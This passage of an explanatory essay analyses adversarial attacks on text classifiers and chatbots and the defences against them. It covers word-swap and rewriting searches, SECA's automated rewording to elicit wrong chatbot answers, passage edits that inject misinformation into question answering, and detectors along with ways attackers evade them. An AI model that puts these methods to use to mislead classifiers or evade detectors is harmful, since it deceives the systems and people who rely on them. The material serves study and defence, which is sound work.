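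The same formula applies to word swaps. TextFooler changes about nine words in a 39-word news item. If each swap preserved the meaning with probability 0.95, the whole item would keep its meaning 63% of the time, slightly more often than the ten-sentence rewrite. But raters in the study by Hauser and colleagues accepted only 24% of TextFooler's actual swaps. A careful rewrite can therefore preserve meaning more reliably than several careless swaps. A single swap has a better yield mainly because it gives the attacker only one chance to make a mistake.

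### 77 queries or 3,226

The search method can matter more than the size of each change. Morris and colleagues compared two ways of searching for word swaps in 1,000 film reviews, using the same candidate words and checks for both. TextFooler's greedy search goes through the words in order of importance and keeps the best swap each time. A genetic algorithm keeps many partly altered texts at once, combines the best of them and alters the results again.

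| Checks applied | Search | Attack success rate | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | greedy | 91.1% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | genetic | 95.0% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's stricter checks | greedy | 10.6% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted's stricter checks | genetic | 12.0% | 4,432 |

With TextFooler's checks, the genetic search used 42 times as many queries and fooled the classifier on 39 more reviews out of 1,000, which is about 81,000 extra queries for each extra success. With the stricter checks, each extra success took about 315,000 extra queries.

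With the strict checks, the greedy search uses most of its few queries to rank words. The reviews average 20 words, and the program uses one query per word for ranking. Only about seven queries go to candidates, because the filter has already discarded nearly all the others. Running a check before the query can save the attacker a lot of money when queries are expensive.

Both searches only swap words, so a difference in query counts between a word-swap attack and a rewriting attack doesn't by itself show that rewrites are harder to search for. A greedy search over whole sentences may well need fewer queries than a genetic search over words.

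### Sentences and words in one search

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) combine the two kinds of change in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, rewriting some sentences and swapping single words in others. They treat a document as a list of positions, each with a few possible replacements. The attacker looks for the set S of at most m positions that maximizes f(S), the highest probability of the wrong label that can be reached by changing only the positions in S.

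In their example, "I like to eat lunch in this cafe" can become "I love to have brunch in this eatery". A strict check would reject this version because "brunch" moves the meal to a different time of day. If each word can also be left unchanged, the listed replacements allow 1,296 versions of the sentence. The number of combinations grows exponentially with length. Ten words with 50 candidates each, as in TextFooler, have about 10¹⁷ combinations.

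Lei and colleagues prove that finding the best combination is NP-hard for classifiers in general, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case in a reasonable time. A greedy search is much cheaper and comes with a guarantee if changes have diminishing returns. Formally, whenever the set X is contained in the set Y, adding a new position x must satisfy

f(X ∪ {x}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {x}) − f(Y)

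A change helps at least as much when the attacker has made few other changes as when they have made many. A function with this property is called submodular. If f is submodular, the greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible value. For example, if the best set of changes would give the wrong label a probability of 0.9, the greedy search reaches at least 0.57, enough to flip a classifier with two labels.

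The proofs of this property cover two simplified networks of types that were common in 2019, one of them with a single hidden number at each step. They don't cover the transformers in use today, where one change can make another more effective. The guarantee also doesn't apply to meaning, because f measures only the classifier's output.

To speed up the search, Lei and colleagues use the classifier's gradients, which indicate how strongly its output responds to each word. The search picks the words with the largest gradients and tries combinations of replacements for them, so it can change several words in one step. TextFooler can't do this because it has access only to the classifier's output.

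Their examples show what can go wrong when an attack rewrites sentences. In a news item about a police chase, the suspect "tried to get into a house through the back door". In the altered version he tries to "get in the home", with no mention of the back door. A message about programming recommends a book with "Please consult John M. Chambers", followed by the title. The altered version begins "Contact John M. Chambers", which sends the reader to the author instead of his book. A word-by-word comparison would flag little in either case.

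Paraphrasing each sentence separately makes verification easier. If a passage has ten sentences and the attacker has five paraphrases of each, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible versions, since each sentence can also stay as it is. The attacker can cover all of them by checking just the 50 paraphrases against their originals, although these checks miss errors that arise between sentences. A greedy search that ends up changing all ten sentences tries at most 275 versions (50 in the first round, 45 in the second and so on). It reuses the same 50 paraphrases, so it needs less generation and checking than rewriting the whole passage at every step.

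### When the aim is to change the meaning

An editor who wants to change a passage's meaning has an easier job, and a program can do much of it. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, tested whether question-answering systems answer from the passage they are given or repeat what they memorized in training. Their program finds a passage whose answer is a name, date or number and replaces that answer wherever it occurs. In one passage, it replaces Germany with Taiwan, so the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917.

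The researchers themselves graded 80 to 100 examples of each kind of replacement. They judged whether the new answer fitted the passage grammatically and whether a reader looking for the answer would pick it out.

| Replacement, with an example for "Saint Peter" | Fluent | Reader finds the intended answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 91% |
| Another name for the same person or thing ("Simon Peter") | 86% | 80% |
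| A random answer of the same type ("Mary Quant") | 84% | 82% |
| A name of the same type, chosen by popularity ("John Wayne") | 98% | 87% |
| An answer of a different type ("the United Nations") | 16% | – |

Only the replacements in the second row are meant to keep the meaning, but they read less fluently than names chosen by popularity, which replaced Saint Peter with a film star. The samples are small, but the 12-point gap is probably not due to chance. One possible reason is that the other names listed for Saint Peter include "Petrus" and "Pope Peter", which suit some sentences better than others. An editor who doesn't care about the meaning has many more names to choose from.

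Verification is also easier when the aim is a false statement, because nobody has to confirm that Taiwan and Germany are different places. Longpre and colleagues say the main advantage of their program over human annotation is its low cost at large scale.

Pan, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation*, used both people and a program to turn Wikipedia passages into fluent, realistic versions that contradicted the originals. Mechanical Turk workers took five minutes per passage on average and earned $1.00. They had to make at least one more edit than the passage had sentences, and at least one edit had to rewrite half a sentence or more. Three graduate students then checked the work.

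The program, BART-FG, hides a name or phrase and has a language model fill the gap with something different. It repeats this several times per sentence, so later edits can fit earlier ones. For example, after changing "Santa Clara" to "Atlanta", it can change "California" to "Georgia".

Both people and the program, BART-FG, often replaced names and numbers, but only people commonly rewrote whole sentences. In one example, the original quotes a study that calls boycotts of child labour "blunt instruments" that can harm the children. In the human version, the study finds no major harm and recommends boycotts as the best solution. Pan and colleagues attribute the difference to the deep reading comprehension that such rewriting requires. The test's design explains it at least as well, because the instructions told the workers to make a long edit, while BART-FG could only fill gaps in existing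 sentences.

Despite the extra effort, the human fakes were no more effective than the machine ones. Question-answering systems were shown the real passage with one human fake and two machine fakes, and the human fakes misled them no more often. Most of the questions were about a simple fact, so replacing a name was enough. A program can also produce far more fakes. BART-FG's edits to names alone yielded 18,233 different passages. At five minutes and a dollar each, writing as many by hand would have taken about 1,500 hours and cost $18,233.

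### What an hour of human work buys

*Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration* (You and Lowd, 2022) describes a planned experiment in which people attack classifiers with and without help from a program. The planned times and payments give a rough idea of the labour of swapping words by hand. Each session would cover about 15 examples.

| Task | Time per session | Pay per session | Cost per example |
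|---|---|---|---|
| Read and rate a program's altered texts | under 30 minutes | $12 | $0.80 |
| Alter texts unaided, seeing only the classifier's answer | 60 minutes | $28 | $1.87 |
| Choose from the program's suggested swaps | 90 minutes | $40 | $2.67 |
| Alter texts with the most important words highlighted | 90 minutes | $40 | $2.67 |

These figures are budgets, not measurements. You and Lowd ran a pilot with 532 examples that they made themselves. They found that people put in more effort than the programs but used fewer queries, and that help from a program made the work easier. They also found that human texts were of higher quality, but this finding is less secure because they rated their own texts.

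An example from You and Lowd shows how hard it is to keep the meaning even with human help. A film review mentions "Pabst Blue Ribbon beer". A program replaced "Blue" with "disconsolate", and a person then changed the phrase to "Pabst cheap beer", which fooled the classifier. They present this as a correct version. It reads better, but it drops "Blue Ribbon" from the brand name and adds an opinion about the price.

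They also budgeted 20 to 25 cents for each outside rating, with three raters per example, so verifying an example would cost 60 to 75 cents, or about a third of the cost of altering a text by hand. When a program altered the text, generation cost almost nothing, so the ratings would already have been the main expense in 2022.

### SECA's 270 rewrites

Since then, language models have taken over the rewriting. In SECA, the attack on chatbots by Liang and colleagues, a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, writes the new versions of a question. The search always keeps three versions. In each round, it does the following:

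1. The small model writes three rewordings of each version, nine in all. A random choice of instructions ("craft a nuanced restatement", for example) makes it less likely that they all come out the same.
2. The program feeds each rewording to the attacked chatbot and records the probability of a chosen wrong answer.
3. If a rewording makes the wrong answer more likely than the best version so far does, the program sends it to a larger model, GPT-4.1-Mini, which compares it with the original question.
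4. The program adds the rewordings that pass to the three current versions and keeps the best three.

Thirty rounds produce 270 rewordings per question. The paper sets the search to stop early if the log-probability of the wrong answer exceeds 1.0. A log-probability can't exceed 0, so the search as described always runs all thirty rounds.

Far fewer rewordings should reach the larger model. If their effects on the chatbot were random and every one passed, only about eight of the 270 would beat the best version so far and need a check. The real number is probably higher, because the search is meant to improve over time and later rewordings don't have to beat the rejected ones.

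Even with a more expensive checker, most of the money can therefore go into rewording. Suppose a check costs four times as much as a rewording. If 30 of the 270 rewordings reach the checker, checking them costs as much as 120 rewordings, less than half of what the search spends on rewording. Checking costs more than rewording only if more than a quarter of the rewordings reach the checker.

Attacking one chatbot with 100 questions took 8 to 16 hours on a graphics processor, or about 5 to 10 minutes per question. OpenAI charges separately for the two GPT-4.1 models, which run on its own machines.

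The extra work of rewording has to be weighed against how much it raises the success rate. An attack counts as successful if at least one of 30 answers is wrong in the required way. By that measure, rewording succeeds 80% of the time against the small Llama model, but the original questions already succeed 48% of the time. Against a Qwen model, rewording raised the rate from 10% to 37%. These figures depend on a judge that wrongly accepts about a quarter or more of the changed questions, so the real gains may be smaller.

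Whole-sentence rewriting was mainly human work in the comparison by Pan and colleagues. SECA shows that it no longer is, but SECA rewrites single questions, most of them short. It doesn't test ten-sentence passages, where errors add up across the rewritten sentences.

### The price of 300 words

Language model providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. A passage of 300 English words has about 400 tokens. Rewriting it with a model takes about 900 tokens, including the instructions, the original and the new version. Having a model compare the two versions takes about 1,000 tokens, including both versions and a short verdict. Prices differ widely between models and change often, so the following figures are based on an assumed price of $10 per million tokens for both input and output.

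The lowest price for human labels is the six cents that Morris and colleagues paid. But a person reading 240 words a minute needs two and a half minutes to read both versions of the passage once. At the rate Pan and colleagues paid, $1.00 for five minutes, that costs 50 cents.

| Work on one 300-word passage | Cost |
|---|---|
| A model rewrites it | $0.009 |
| A model compares the two versions | $0.010 |
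| A person edits it, at the price per passage paid by Pan and colleagues | $1.00 |
| Five people compare the versions at six cents each | $0.30 |
| Five people read both versions in full at 50 cents each | $2.50 |

The $1 estimate for editing may be too low, since that payment was for changing parts of a Wikipedia passage, not for rewriting 300 words completely. A model that reasons at length before it answers would also cost more than the table shows. But these details hardly matter, because at the assumed token price the five cheapest labels cost over 30 times as much as the rewrite. The two would cost the same only if tokens cost about $333 per million.

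When people have to confirm a single rewrite, checking it now costs more than writing it. When a person did the writing, it cost more than five quick labels. Now those labels cost far more than the writing, and careful labels cost nearly 300 times as much as the writing.

The costs are closer when an attack searches through many rewrites. If an attack like SECA wrote 270 versions of the 300-word passage, the writing would cost $2.43. Thirty checks by a model would add 30 cents, and if the attacked system charged the same price, having it read every version would add $1.08. The total would be $3.81, compared with $2.50 for five careful readers of the final text. If a small model wrote the versions at a tenth of the price, the writing would cost 24 cents and the total would fall to $1.62, again less than the human check. In a fully automatic attack, where only a model checks the meaning, generating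 candidates and querying the attacked system together still cost more than verification.

A cheap model can also reduce the amount of human checking, even if it makes many mistakes. If six of ten rewrites keep their meaning, as in the yield calculation, and five people read each one carefully, the labels cost $25, or $4.17 per valid text. If a model screens the rewrites first and accepts all the valid ones and a quarter of the others, people read seven texts instead of ten. The cost per valid text then drops to about $2.92, plus three cents for the models. The human check would still account for 99% of the total cost.

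If the model accepted only half of the valid rewrites and none of the others, three texts would remain. Human checking would cost $2.50 per text, but the attacker would need to generate twice as many rewrites to end up with six. At a cent per rewrite, that adds little to the cost. The bigger loss is in variety, because the model may reject the thorough rewordings that a study of paraphrase needs.

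Researchers need the human check to show that a system made a real mistake, but not everyone does. A spammer, who according to You and Lowd may already use software to rewrite messages, only needs a message that gets through and still sells the product. If one version in ten loses its point, sending another costs less than paying someone to read all ten. A defender who rewrites incoming messages has to spend computing time on every message, including the harmless ones.

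## Screening incoming text without a trusted original

When a trusted original is on file, as with a contract that the other party returns, a comparison program lists every word that someone has added, removed or replaced. It compares characters instead of meanings, so it catches even a digit "1" in place of the letter "l". It doesn't score changes against a threshold, so an attacker gains nothing by searching for a change that scores well. A semantic check then only has to judge whether the listed changes matter. A corrected typo doesn't matter, but changing a payment period from 30 days to 60 does.

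Listing the changes from the copy on file works badly if the other party has reworded every clause, since the list then covers the whole contract. It also fails if somebody has tampered with that copy. Most incoming text has no copy on file, so the usual substitute is to examine how the classifier's output depends on the text. If the output depends on a few odd words, somebody may have put them there to produce it.

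### Replacing rare words with common ones

Word-swap attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, measured this on film reviews altered by PWWS. A typical replaced word occurred about 1,000 times in the classifier's training data, and a typical replacement about 80 times. Their detector tries to reverse the swap:

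1. It marks every word in the incoming text that is rarer in the training data than a set limit.
2. For each marked word, it collects synonyms from WordNet and the nearest neighbours among word vectors.
3. It puts in the most common of these candidates, provided that it is more common than the marked word.
4. It runs the classifier on the incoming text X and the new version X′, and compares the confidence in the label y that the classifier gave to X. It flags the text if f(X)ᵧ − f(X′)ᵧ exceeds a threshold.

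In one example, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which the classifier labeled negative with 56.3% confidence. The detector changed the two rare words back to "smart" and "sweet", and confidence in "negative" fell to 0.1%, a drop large enough to be a clear sign of an attack.

Mozes and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag at most 10% of unaltered validation texts. They tested it on four attacks that swap in synonyms: PWWS, a genetic algorithm and two simpler programs. On IMDb reviews, the detector caught between 76% and 92% of the altered texts that had fooled a RoBERTa classifier, and wrongly flagged 9.3% of unaltered ones. On the much shorter texts of SST-2, it caught between 57% and 75%, and wrongly flagged 11.4% of unaltered ones.

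Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, tested the same detector again on PWWS, using four datasets and up to four classifiers for each. Half the texts were altered, and the detector's accuracy ranged from 63.0% to 91.5%. These results probably overstate how well it works, because PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet and the detector searches WordNet for the original words.

An attacker could avoid rare words. When Mozes and colleagues limited the attacks to replacements as common as the original words, the attacks succeeded considerably less often because they had fewer candidates. But they didn't report how well their detector caught the attacks that still succeeded. A sentence-level attack may not need rare words. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) gives an example in which "I want to kill you" becomes "I would love to send you to heaven today" and gets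 past a hate-speech detector. The new sentence uses only everyday words, so Mozes and colleagues' detector might find nothing to replace.

### Comparing several classifiers

Attackers usually search for a text that fools one particular classifier, and other classifiers often still label that text correctly. *SEPP* (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2021) uses this disagreement to detect attacks. It runs five classifiers on each text, measures the difference between the main classifier's confidence and that of each other classifier, and counts how many of the others choose a different label. A small neural network then uses these numbers to predict whether the text has been tampered with.

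One of their examples is a negative review of the film *Caddyshack II*, in which PWWS replaced "script" with "hand" and "ace" with "genius". The main classifier's probability for "positive" rose from 0.13 to 0.68. The other four classifiers' probabilities for the altered review were between 0.11 and 0.33, so all four still classified it as negative.

On equal numbers of original texts and texts altered by PWWS, SEPP was right 94.3% to 97.6% of the time. PWWS uses the same replacements repeatedly, which makes detection easier for any program trained on its output. When Nguyen-Son and colleagues prevented this reuse, SEPP's accuracy was still between 89.6% and 95.9%, but the accuracy of a large BERT model trained to recognise altered film reviews from their wording fell from 92.7% to 50.9%, no better than guessing. Part of that fall may be because the training set shrank from 26,531 texts to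 1,682. Averaging the five classifiers' predictions did nearly as well as SEPP in most of these tests, so the gain comes mainly from having other classifiers to compare with.

The results don't include a separate false-alarm rate, and the rate in practice may be higher than the accuracy suggests. PWWS only attacks texts that the main classifier gets right, so the originals in these pairs should all be easy ones. The method detects the main classifier's mistakes whatever their cause, and that classifier gets about 11% of IMDb reviews wrong without any attack. Nguyen-Son and colleagues show one such review, with probabilities that look just like those of an altered one. The main classifier labels it positive, and the other four label it negative.

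### Finding texts far from the training data

Just before a classifier assigns a label, it represents the text as a vector, which has 768 numbers in BERT. The vectors of ordinary positive reviews form one cluster and those of negative reviews form another. A word-swap attack stops as soon as the label flips, so the altered text tends to end up between the two clusters, where there are few ordinary reviews.

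Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, turn this into a detector. They describe each cluster by its centre μ and a matrix Σ that records how widely it spreads in each direction. The density at a vector z is then proportional to

exp(−½ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

The detector flags texts with low density under the label the classifier chose. To get reliable estimates, it first reduces the 768 numbers to the 100 combinations that vary most, and leaves out the most outlying training texts when it fits the cluster. The detector needs no examples of altered text, which is useful to a defender who doesn't know what attack to expect.

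Yoo and colleagues compared this detector with frequency-guided substitution and with perplexity, a measure of how improbable the wording is under a language model. They set all three to flag 10% of unaltered texts. The table shows the share of altered texts each method caught in attacks on a BERT classifier.

| Data | Attack | Density | Frequency-guided substitution | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
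| IMDb | TextFooler | 96.6% | 84.6% | 48.7% |
| IMDb | PWWS | 87.8% | 88.2% | 37.8% |
| IMDb | BAE | 93.8% | 62.1% | 27.0% |
| IMDb | TFAdjusted | 98.8% | 72.6% | 24.5% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 95.8% | 82.4% | 75.7% |
| AG News | PWWS | 88.7% | 91.0% | 70.8% |
| AG News | BAE | 96.6% | 64.3% | 31.2% |
| AG News | TFAdjusted | 98.2% | 63.8% | 32.8% |
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 66.1% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
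| SST-2 | PWWS | 54.3% | 79.9% | 29.2% |
| SST-2 | BAE | 48.0% | 34.7% | 22.2% |

Frequency-guided substitution worked best against PWWS, as expected since the two share a dictionary, and much worse against BAE, which picks words that fit the sentence. Density was the strongest method overall, but it missed between a third and a half of the attacks on the short texts of SST-2. TFAdjusted produced too few successful texts on SST-2 to test.

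An attacker who knows about the density detector can keep altering the text after the label flips, until it sits well inside the wrong cluster. Yoo and colleagues tried this with PWWS on a RoBERTa classifier. The chance that the density detector ranked an altered review as more suspicious than an unaltered one fell from 97.2% to 92.0%. For frequency-guided substitution, the same chance rose from 93.6% to 95.3%, presumably because the longer search puts in more rare words. So each method partly makes up for the other's weaknesses.

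### Unstable predictions and false statements

All these methods test whether a classifier's answer is reliable, not whether the text is true. Rusert describes two more such methods. One removes each word in turn and measures how the classifier's output changes, and the other adds a fixed disturbance to the input and checks whether the label flips.

In the earlier example, a complaint to an airline about a missed flight in San Jose is altered by changing the city to Denver. Both names are common, so frequency-guided substitution would not replace "Denver". Five sentiment classifiers would all label the complaint negative, and its vector would lie among those of other complaints. None of the detectors would flag the text, which is correct by their own standard because the sentiment classifier has not made a mistake.

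The same can happen when the changed word does affect the correct label, as when the text was changed to call Teck a maid instead of an athlete. Every fact-checking classifier may then correctly change its prediction, which makes the new prediction stable.

Failed attacks show the same limitation. Yoo and colleagues usually left out altered texts that hadn't changed the classifier's answer. When they included these texts, detection of BAE and TFAdjusted got much worse, because many of those attacks fail. A failed attack doesn't harm the classification, but it matters to someone who wants to know what customers really wrote, because altered texts that the detector misses enter the collection.

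The detector can also flag text from honest writers. If a reviewer describes a film with a rare word such as "odoriferous", the detector may flag the review when replacing that word changes the prediction.

### Random synonyms in every input

A defender can also skip detection and rewrite every text before classifying it. Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, do this with random synonyms. For each text, their program picks what share of the words to replace, which words, and a synonym for each. During training, it makes a new random version of each text every time, so that the classifier learns to give many versions the same label. It also substitutes words in every incoming text, which may replace an attacker's chosen word or change the words around it.

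Wang and Wang tested the method on three attacks that swap synonyms, of which PWWS was the most damaging. These are the accuracies on 1,000 IMDb reviews:

| Classifier | Unaltered, no defence | Unaltered, random synonyms | PWWS, no defence | PWWS, random synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88.8% | 87.0% | 26.3% | 82.2% |
| Bi-LSTM | 89.5% | 86.5% | 27.3% | 79.3% |
| Word-CNN | 87.6% | 87.8% | 13.5% | 81.2% |

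These are large gains for a small loss on ordinary reviews. But all three classifiers are small networks with older architectures than BERT, and they might gain more from such training than a current model would. PWWS can also replace names with other names, but Wang and Wang turned that feature off, so their results don't cover name swaps.

A language model can also do the rewriting, as in *ExplainableGuard*, which repairs suspicious words. This would presumably remove misspellings and strange synonyms more cleanly than random choice. But a faithful rewrite preserves the meaning of the text it receives, so it would not change which city a complaint about Denver refers to.

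### False statements in scientific answers

Sometimes a language model has the relevant facts, or should have them. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find a false statement in a scientific answer without seeing the correct version.

The true answers are the best-rated replies to well-rated questions on AskScience, a strictly moderated Reddit forum. A language model changed each answer by either negating a factual sentence or replacing a technical term with a different one, as when "your DNA" became "your RNA". An entailment model removed replacements that were synonyms. Human annotators kept a changed answer only if it was coherent and false, and marked the error precisely. In the last batch of 400, they rejected more than 40%. The final collection has 1,001 pairs of true and false answers, 527 with a negation and 474 with a replaced term.

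Nine models judged single answers as true or false. In separate tasks, they had to find the error in an answer identified as false, and replace a marked false term with the right one. The table shows five of the larger models. The share of true answers rejected is calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming half the answers were false.

| Model | Correct verdicts | False answers caught | True answers rejected | Found the negated sentence | Found the replaced term | Restored the term |
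|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 71% | 75% | 34% | 61% | 46% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 66% | 33% | 66% | 47% | 28% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 90% | 55% | 69% | 13% | 16% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65% | 58% | 27% | 44% | 46% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 41% | 18% | 59% | 7% | 21% |

The four smallest models got 49% to 58% of verdicts right, where guessing would give 50%. Llama-3.3-70B caught 90% of false answers, largely because it rejected most answers, including more than half of the true ones.

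The models usually found negations more easily than replaced terms, partly because of the scoring. For a negation, a model only had to name the right sentence, and an answer of 500 to 1,000 characters has few sentences. For a replaced term, it had to pick out the words themselves. When models picked the wrong words, their choice was usually unrelated to the error, and often it was another scientific term in the answer.

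A second version is useful as a reference only if the checker knows which one to trust. Giving the models both versions without telling them which was correct didn't reliably help. When they had to pick the correct one, six of the nine did worse than on single answers. GPT-4o fell from 67% to 60%, though Gemma-3-12B rose from 65% to 71%.

All nine models are old, and newer ones may well do better on these answers. But GPT-5.4 also did badly in the 2026 study of real published errors. The two results aren't directly comparable, because every false answer in *ReFACT* contains a planted error, while published errors are rare.

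### Looking claims up

The models in *ReFACT* had to rely on memory. A checker that can search documents has something closer to a trusted original, at least for public facts. It could look up which city hosted a football final, but not whether someone missed a flight, because that leaves no public record. The airline could check that in its own bookings.

The documents may also disagree. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) cites 2024 work by Liu and colleagues in which Google returned conflicting evidence for 25% of unambiguous factual questions. A checker that rejects every claim contradicted by some source will therefore reject many true ones. Accepting every claim that some source supports would let a false claim through if even one inaccurate page supported it.

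Shared names can make a true statement look false. The statement that George Washington was a jazz trombonist is true of a man born in 1907, but most pages about George Washington would contradict it. Facts also change. In another of Liu and Roth's examples, a model's stored knowledge has Andy Jassy as the head of Amazon Web Services, while a newer document names Matt Garman. Liu and Roth also report that language models tend to favour retrieved evidence that agrees with their stored knowledge, so a model with outdated knowledge may favour an outdated page.

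### One altered text in a hundred

Most of these tests used about as many altered texts as unaltered ones. Altered texts are probably much rarer on a real website, so a far larger share of alarms there would be false.

If a share p of texts is altered, and a detector flags a share t of those and a share f of the rest, then

share of flagged texts that are altered = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

In the survey, readers who saw no originals suspected about 60% of altered texts and about 21% of unaltered ones. At those rates, if 1% of 10,000 texts were altered, readers would suspect 60 of the 100 altered texts and 2,079 of the 9,900 others. Only 60 of the 2,139 suspected texts, or 2.8%, would be altered. For at least half of the suspected texts to be altered, readers who still caught 60% of altered texts could suspect no more than 0.6% of unaltered ones.

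A lack of suspicion is also weak evidence that a text is unaltered. Of the 7,861 texts that readers would let through, 40 (0.5%) are altered, compared with 1% of all incoming texts.

Better detectors would also flag mostly unaltered text when alterations are rare. If one text in a hundred were altered, about 2.2% of the answers rejected by the best model in *ReFACT* would be altered. The density detector caught 98.8% of TFAdjusted's altered IMDb reviews and wrongly flagged 10% of unaltered ones, so about 9% of the reviews it flagged would be altered at the same rate of alteration.

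Yoo and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their data. In one test with about nine unaltered reviews for every altered one, the detector still caught 98.8% of the altered reviews, but its F1 fell from 95.0% to 73.7%. If the ratio were exactly nine to one, the detector would flag 99 altered and 90 unaltered reviews out of every 1,000, so nearly half of its alarms would be false.

### A filter before the costly check

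False alarms are less of a problem if an alarm only leads to a closer look. Rusert describes a website where a classifier rejects some posts outright, a detector examines those that pass, and a human moderator reviews only the posts the detector flags.

The next table applies this idea to the same 10,000 texts. The filter catches 90% of altered texts and flags 10% of the others, roughly as the density detector did on longer texts. The careful check is hypothetical. It catches 95% of altered texts, wrongly flags 2% of the others, and makes its errors independently of the filter.

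| Screening | Altered texts flagged at the end | Unaltered texts flagged at the end | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers see every text | 60 | 2,079 | 2.8% |
| Filter alone | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| Filter, then readers | 54 | 208 | 21% |
| Careful check of every text | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Filter, then careful check | 86 | 20 | 81% |

Using the filter before the careful check cuts the number of careful checks from 10,000 to 1,080 and makes the alarms far more reliable. In practice, the figures would probably be worse, because the filter's and the readers' errors won't be independent. A filter that flags odd wording sends readers oddly worded texts, which they are more likely to suspect too. If they suspected 40% of the unaltered texts the filter sent them, only 12% of their suspicions would be right.

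Someone can also provoke a filter's false alarms on purpose, as Rusert shows, which would send moderators more harmless texts to read.

The second stage checks only the texts the filter flags, so it can't catch the ten altered texts the filter misses in this example. Carefully checking every text would catch nine or ten more altered texts than the two stages together, but would take 8,920 extra checks, or about 940 for each extra text found. This is clearly a waste for spam, but may be worthwhile for death threats.

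The calculation changes when the filter is weak. On SST-2, the density detector caught only 48% of BAE's texts. At that rate, the first stage would miss more than half of the altered texts, and checking everything would find one extra altered text for about every 180 checks.

A fluent name swap is the worst case. If the filter is no more likely to flag one than to flag an unaltered text, it flags about 10 of 100 such swaps, along with 990 unaltered texts. The careful check would then find nine or ten altered texts among the 1,000 flagged, no more than in 1,000 picked at random.

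### Rewriting every text or checking the flagged ones

Unlike an attacker, a defender who rewrites every incoming text at least doesn't need to search for a version that works. The costs below are for 10,000 texts of 300 words each, at the $10 per million tokens assumed earlier for the attacker. They also assume that looking up a claim takes 5,000 tokens, most of them for the documents, and that a person reads 240 words a minute and is paid $12 an hour.

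| Treatment | Cost per text | All 10,000 texts | The 1,080 flagged texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model reads the text and gives a verdict | $0.005 | $50 | $5.40 |
| A model rewrites the text | $0.009 | $90 | $9.72 |
| A model compares the text with retrieved documents | $0.05 | $500 | $54 |
| A person reads the text once | $0.25 | $2,500 | $270 |

Having a model rewrite every text costs a third as much as having people read the flagged ones, and swapping in random synonyms costs almost nothing. For a defender who only wants the classifier to work, the cost of rewriting is therefore often a minor concern, and the errors it adds to ordinary texts can matter more.

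Wang and Wang's defence lowered an LSTM's accuracy by 1.8 points on unaltered reviews and raised it by 55.9 points on reviews altered by PWWS. If a is the share of altered reviews, the defence raises overall accuracy only when 55.9a > 1.8(1 − a), or when more than 3.1% of reviews are altered. When altered reviews are rarer than that, the small loss on unaltered reviews outweighs the large gain on altered ones. The 1.8-point loss is uncertain because the test used only 1,000 reviews, and the Word-CNN had no such loss.

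Suppose again that 1% of reviews are altered. Without a defence, the LSTM would classify about 88.2% of all reviews correctly. With random synonyms as the defence, it would classify about 87.0% correctly. If the website used the defended classifier only for reviews that the filter flags, and the ordinary one for the rest, accuracy would be about 88.5%. This assumes that flagged reviews are no harder to classify than the others, which is optimistic. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the combination.

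Overall accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but a website's operators may be willing to misjudge a few more harmless reviews to stop one altered threat. Rewriting everything can then be the better choice, even at 1%.

If other people will read the text, the website should show them the version that arrived and give the rewritten one only to the classifier. Otherwise it would alter the words of 9,900 people who had done nothing wrong, and some of those texts would no longer say what their authors meant.
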